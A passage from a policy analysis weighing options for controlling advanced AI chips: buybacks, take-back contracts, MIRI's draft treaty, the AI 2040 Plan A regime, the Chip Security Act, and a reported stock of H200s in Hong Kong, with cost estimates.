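Unlike IAEA inspectors, chip inspectors would need to know what the hardware is being used for as well as how much of it there is, and owners would worry about exposing their models and their customers' data. One design addresses this by copying the data that passes between servers, keeping the copy on site and sending inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of it. Later, the inspectors pick random stretches of time that the owner cannot know in advance, and the owner must produce data that matches the fingerprints for checking in a secure system inside the building. Nobody has yet used such a system to enforce an international agreement.

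Setting priorities is simpler for uranium than for chips. International security guidelines put fresh HEU containing at least 5 kg of U-235 in the highest category, whoever holds it. A useful ranking of chips would depend on how many are connected, how fast the links are, and whether anyone monitors their use. Ten thousand chips in one data center would rank far above the same number spread over 1,250 hospitals. The owners at the top of such a list would be the least willing to sell, so the ranking would help inspectors more than buyers.

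### Take-back terms in new contracts

Before delivering nuclear material, a supplier can get the buyer to agree to return it. In 2005 Russia and Iran signed an agreement under which Russia would fuel the Bushehr power reactor and Iran would send the spent fuel back. Chip makers could write similar terms into new sales, or lease chips instead of selling them. When a lease ended, the leasing company would have to destroy the chips or pass them to a registered buyer.

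For chips that companies buy outright, the seller could charge a deposit and refund it when the owner returns the chip. To compete with the second-hand market, the refund would have to be at least as high as the resale price. If a $31,000 chip lost 30% of its value each year, that price after five years would be

$31,000 × 0.7⁵ ≈ $5,200

If the chip kept 25% of its value, as Nvidia guarantees in its leasing arrangement, the refund would have to be $7,750. Chip prices could also recover, as rents did in 2026, so a fixed deposit might be too small. An owner who still had work for the chip could keep running it, so the deposit would mainly prevent untracked resale.

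Take-back terms cannot cover chips that are already installed, but if total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips will make up only 16% of it in two years. Terms that applied to every new chip would by then cover the other 84%, without the government buying anything. Chinese manufacturers' chips would be left out unless those companies adopted the same terms.

### MIRI's draft agreement

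Two detailed plans for controlling AI chips rely on registration and supervision, with little or no role for purchases. The stricter one is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article V sets the 120-day deadline for bringing every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Owners could keep legal title. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at first, and would certify any destruction.

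The threshold is low in price as well as in computing power, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a cluster of exactly 16 H100s could still pass the lower limit in 18 days without entering a monitored building, though it would need about five years to reach the upper one. The treaty therefore depends on small owners asking for permission for runs between those limits.

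MIRI concedes that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the restrictions would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that authoritarian governments might abuse the new powers. It replies that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence is more dangerous and also carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. This argument will persuade only readers who share MIRI's view of the danger.

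Members would enforce the treaty with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, by disrupting a violator's AI development. The plan needs at least the United States and China, because MIRI expects that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company catches up. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

### Plan A and its critics

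*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, lets AI development continue under a gradually rising limit that the United States and China control together. MIRI would instead halt progress toward superintelligence.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan would require chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centers that host the chips to register and accept inspections. A company would need permission to resell its chips. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattacks. Those that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they declared. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government stop them from running at any time. Cruder off switches would serve as a stopgap until that software is ready.

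Some critics called this a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan, replies that American rules for addictive medicines are similar, since drug factories and pharmacies also have to register and submit to inspections, and that most people hardly notice. The author guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. A chip expert he consulted gave a range from the 20th to the 95th.

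The comparison with medicines is fair for paperwork but less reassuring about enforcement, because prescription drugs still reach the black market in large quantities. It also doesn't cover foreign control, since pharmacies don't give a foreign government a way to shut them down.

Astral Codex Ten also points out that the US government adopted demanding rules in January 2026. Chip makers must verify their customers' identities, confirm that those customers verify theirs, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. But those rules came with the decision to allow certain sales to China, whereas Plan A would regulate ordinary American data centers too. Astral Codex Ten accepts that big companies would lose one real freedom, since after 2030 they could no longer release new models whose weights anyone can download.

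He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. If the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, a 3% increase would cancel about one month of that decline. Protecting data centers against foreign intelligence services could cost a good deal more.

The most serious objection is that the agreement might collapse. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought warns that Plan A would create "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that the rules keep out of the most dangerous research. If the rules failed, companies could quickly switch those chips to that research. Iran's stored centrifuges posed a similar risk.

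In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the plan, takes the objection seriously. He suggests a version that limits computing power more directly, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. He also wants researchers to study another option, "GPU arms control", in which countries agree to cap their stock of chips or the number they add. He says the team is still quite uncertain whether governments could prevent or detect secret AI projects.

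The best argument for buying chips rather than supervising them is that a buyback that destroyed them would remove computing power that could drive rapid AI progress. But the buyer would have to remove a lot of it. Larsen's team estimates that if AI researchers had a tenth of the computing power, the period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI would unfold about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. To get that effect, a buyer would have to take nine tenths of the computing power used for research and keep the researchers from replacing it.

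### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress is considering a more modest form of registration. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export. The department could choose among several types, including location checks by ping and periodic inspections at the customer's site. Companies would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.

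The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data center would not need a mechanism if it stayed there with the same company, but it would need one if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company after the rules began. The Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. Because it would produce records only for chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred, it would not provide an inventory of all installed chips.

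An older chip could still meet the requirement if the department accepted inspections, which work on hardware of any age. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" visits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also visit at short notice. A buyer would also need a record of every exported chip's location and user, which Rehman notes the department is allowed but not required to keep.

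The deadlines are long for such a fast-growing industry. An earlier version of the bill gave the department 180 days instead of a year. If the law passed in December 2026 and the department used the full year, about 60% of the computing power in use by the deadline would have entered service during that year, assuming 2.5-fold growth. Stronger mechanisms might take four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. The technology is probably not the main obstacle. Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, that the tracking rules were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

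The Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the Senate's managers planned to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

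Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The same day, Jensen Huang told Scott's committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

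According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's approval was the last the measures needed before being added to the bill. But as of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and both chambers still had to vote on it, so the wording may differ from the March version.

The other two bills would limit supply. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Together they would do some of what the limits on HEU exports did for nuclear removals, though only for China and other countries of concern.

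### Where a purchase could make sense

A general buyback is expensive and achieves little while sellers can restock, but a government could still buy particular chips. Unsold stock is the easiest to buy because the chips are still in boxes, one company probably owns a large number of them, and no customer depends on them yet. But if the manufacturer is free to make more, it can treat the purchase as an ordinary order and replace the chips.

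Bankrupt chip operators would be more promising sellers than healthy ones, whose lenders and customers can each block a sale. Under certain conditions, an American bankruptcy court can approve a sale free of lenders' claims, with the lenders paid from the proceeds. The company can also drop many of its contracts. Without a government bid, the chips might go to dozens of small buyers and become harder to track.

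Used AI chips would be hard to price because, according to SemiAnalysis, the market has no good reference for what they are worth. A government could solve that by promising in advance to buy any failed company's chips at a fixed price, but lenders would then have less to lose and would finance more new chips. The government would do better to bid case by case. A court or regulator might get most of the benefit for much less money by allowing only registered buyers to bid.

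Small clusters are worth buying if inspecting them would cost more. Ignoring interest, the rule is:

buy if purchase price < yearly inspection cost × years until the owner would retire the chips

Take a cluster just above MIRI's threshold whose chips have three years left. It would contain 17 H100s or about 54 A100s.

| Cluster | Purchase price | Yearly inspection cost at which buying becomes cheaper |
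|---|---|---|
| 17 H100s at $31,000 each | $527,000 | $176,000 |
| 54 A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 each | $151,000 to $243,000 | $50,000 to $81,000 |

A few visits a year would probably cost less than any of these amounts, unless the site was very remote. Moving several small clusters into one building, as MIRI suggests, would make inspections even cheaper. Buying would make more sense for the oldest chips, and for owners the government would not have found without an offer.

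### The chips in Hong Kong

The largest known stock of unused AI chips may be in Hong Kong. Reuters reported in early November 2026 that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were there awaiting shipment to mainland China (reprinted in full as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Later accounts repeat this report, so the figure rests on its two unnamed sources. It is at least plausible, since US officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), which cites records released by a House committee.

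The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and better memory, so the stock equals about 600,000 H100s. That is just under 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but 35% of what Chinese firms held then, including smuggled chips. A purchase would barely change the world total, but it could affect the balance between the United States and China.

**Location.** Hong Kong belongs to China but is outside the mainland's customs border. Beijing has told companies to keep their H200s out of the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Companies may use the chips in Hong Kong, and ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report described by The Standard. If all 600,000 were running, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts. The Jerusalem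 Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* suggests that Hong Kong lacks the electricity, so most may stay in storage for now.

Reuters does not say who owns the chips, though the Jerusalem Post headline implies that Nvidia did at some point. If Nvidia still owns them, the US government would deal with one American company and might not have to pay, because it could withdraw permission for the sales and let Nvidia ship the chips to customers elsewhere. If Chinese companies own them, those companies and probably Beijing would have to agree. Beijing is keeping most of these chips out anyway, so it might object less than it would to losing chips already in use on the mainland.

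**Price.** At $31,000 each, the stock would cost $18.6 billion, but mainland prices are much higher. A university procurement in October listed H200s at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), or about $62,500 at seven yuan to the dollar. Reuters' source described an offer of more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about $107,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. An owner who hoped to sell on the mainland would therefore want more than $31,000:

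minimum price = p × mainland price + (1 − p) × price elsewhere

Here p is the chance that Beijing lets the chips in. If p is 50% and we use the procurement price, the minimum is about $46,800 per chip, or $28 billion for the whole stock. Both figures are probably too high, because 600,000 chips arriving at once would push the mainland price down.

The chips are apparently unused, so the government could resell them outside China and recover much of its money, as USEC did with Russian uranium. If it paid $46,800 per chip and resold them at $31,000, it would lose about $9.5 billion plus shipping. The chips would then run in another country, so the world's computing power would not fall.

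According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. The sellers therefore could not easily replace their chips with the same model, but they could buy a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards for over $35 billion. At that price, $18.6 billion would buy about 1.6 million more.

This stock of chips resembles the idle Venezuelan fuel more closely than any working data center does. But buying it makes little sense while Beijing is keeping most of the chips in storage at no cost to the United States. If Beijing stopped doing so, the chips would immediately become more dangerous and more expensive. Before trying to buy them, the US government should find out who owns them.

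### Buying, monitoring or waiting

Monitoring chips in place is much cheaper than buying them. If the equipment and inspections cost 10% of the hardware's price, a government could monitor ten million H100s for the $31 billion it would take to buy one million. Owners could keep doing permitted work, so they would have less reason to resist. But, as in Iran, monitoring works only as long as the host government allows it, whereas destroying chips is irreversible.

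A government could also limit the supply of new chips and wait for old ones to go out of use. It wouldn't have to buy any chips, but this would take a long time. At the failure rate measured for H100s at the Delta cluster, about 92% would still work after ten years. Companies usually retire chips before they fail because better ones arrive, and a supply limit would remove that reason. They might run H100s well into the 2030s, with better software every year, so the old chips would need monitoring that whole time.

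A supply limit would also make a buyback more expensive, because chips that nobody can replace are worth more to their owners. The government could avoid the higher price by buying before the limit begins, but the sellers could then restock. It could instead avoid some of the increase by paying owners a fee in advance for the right to buy their chips at a fixed price once a limit takes effect, though owners who expected a limit soon would ask for a large fee.
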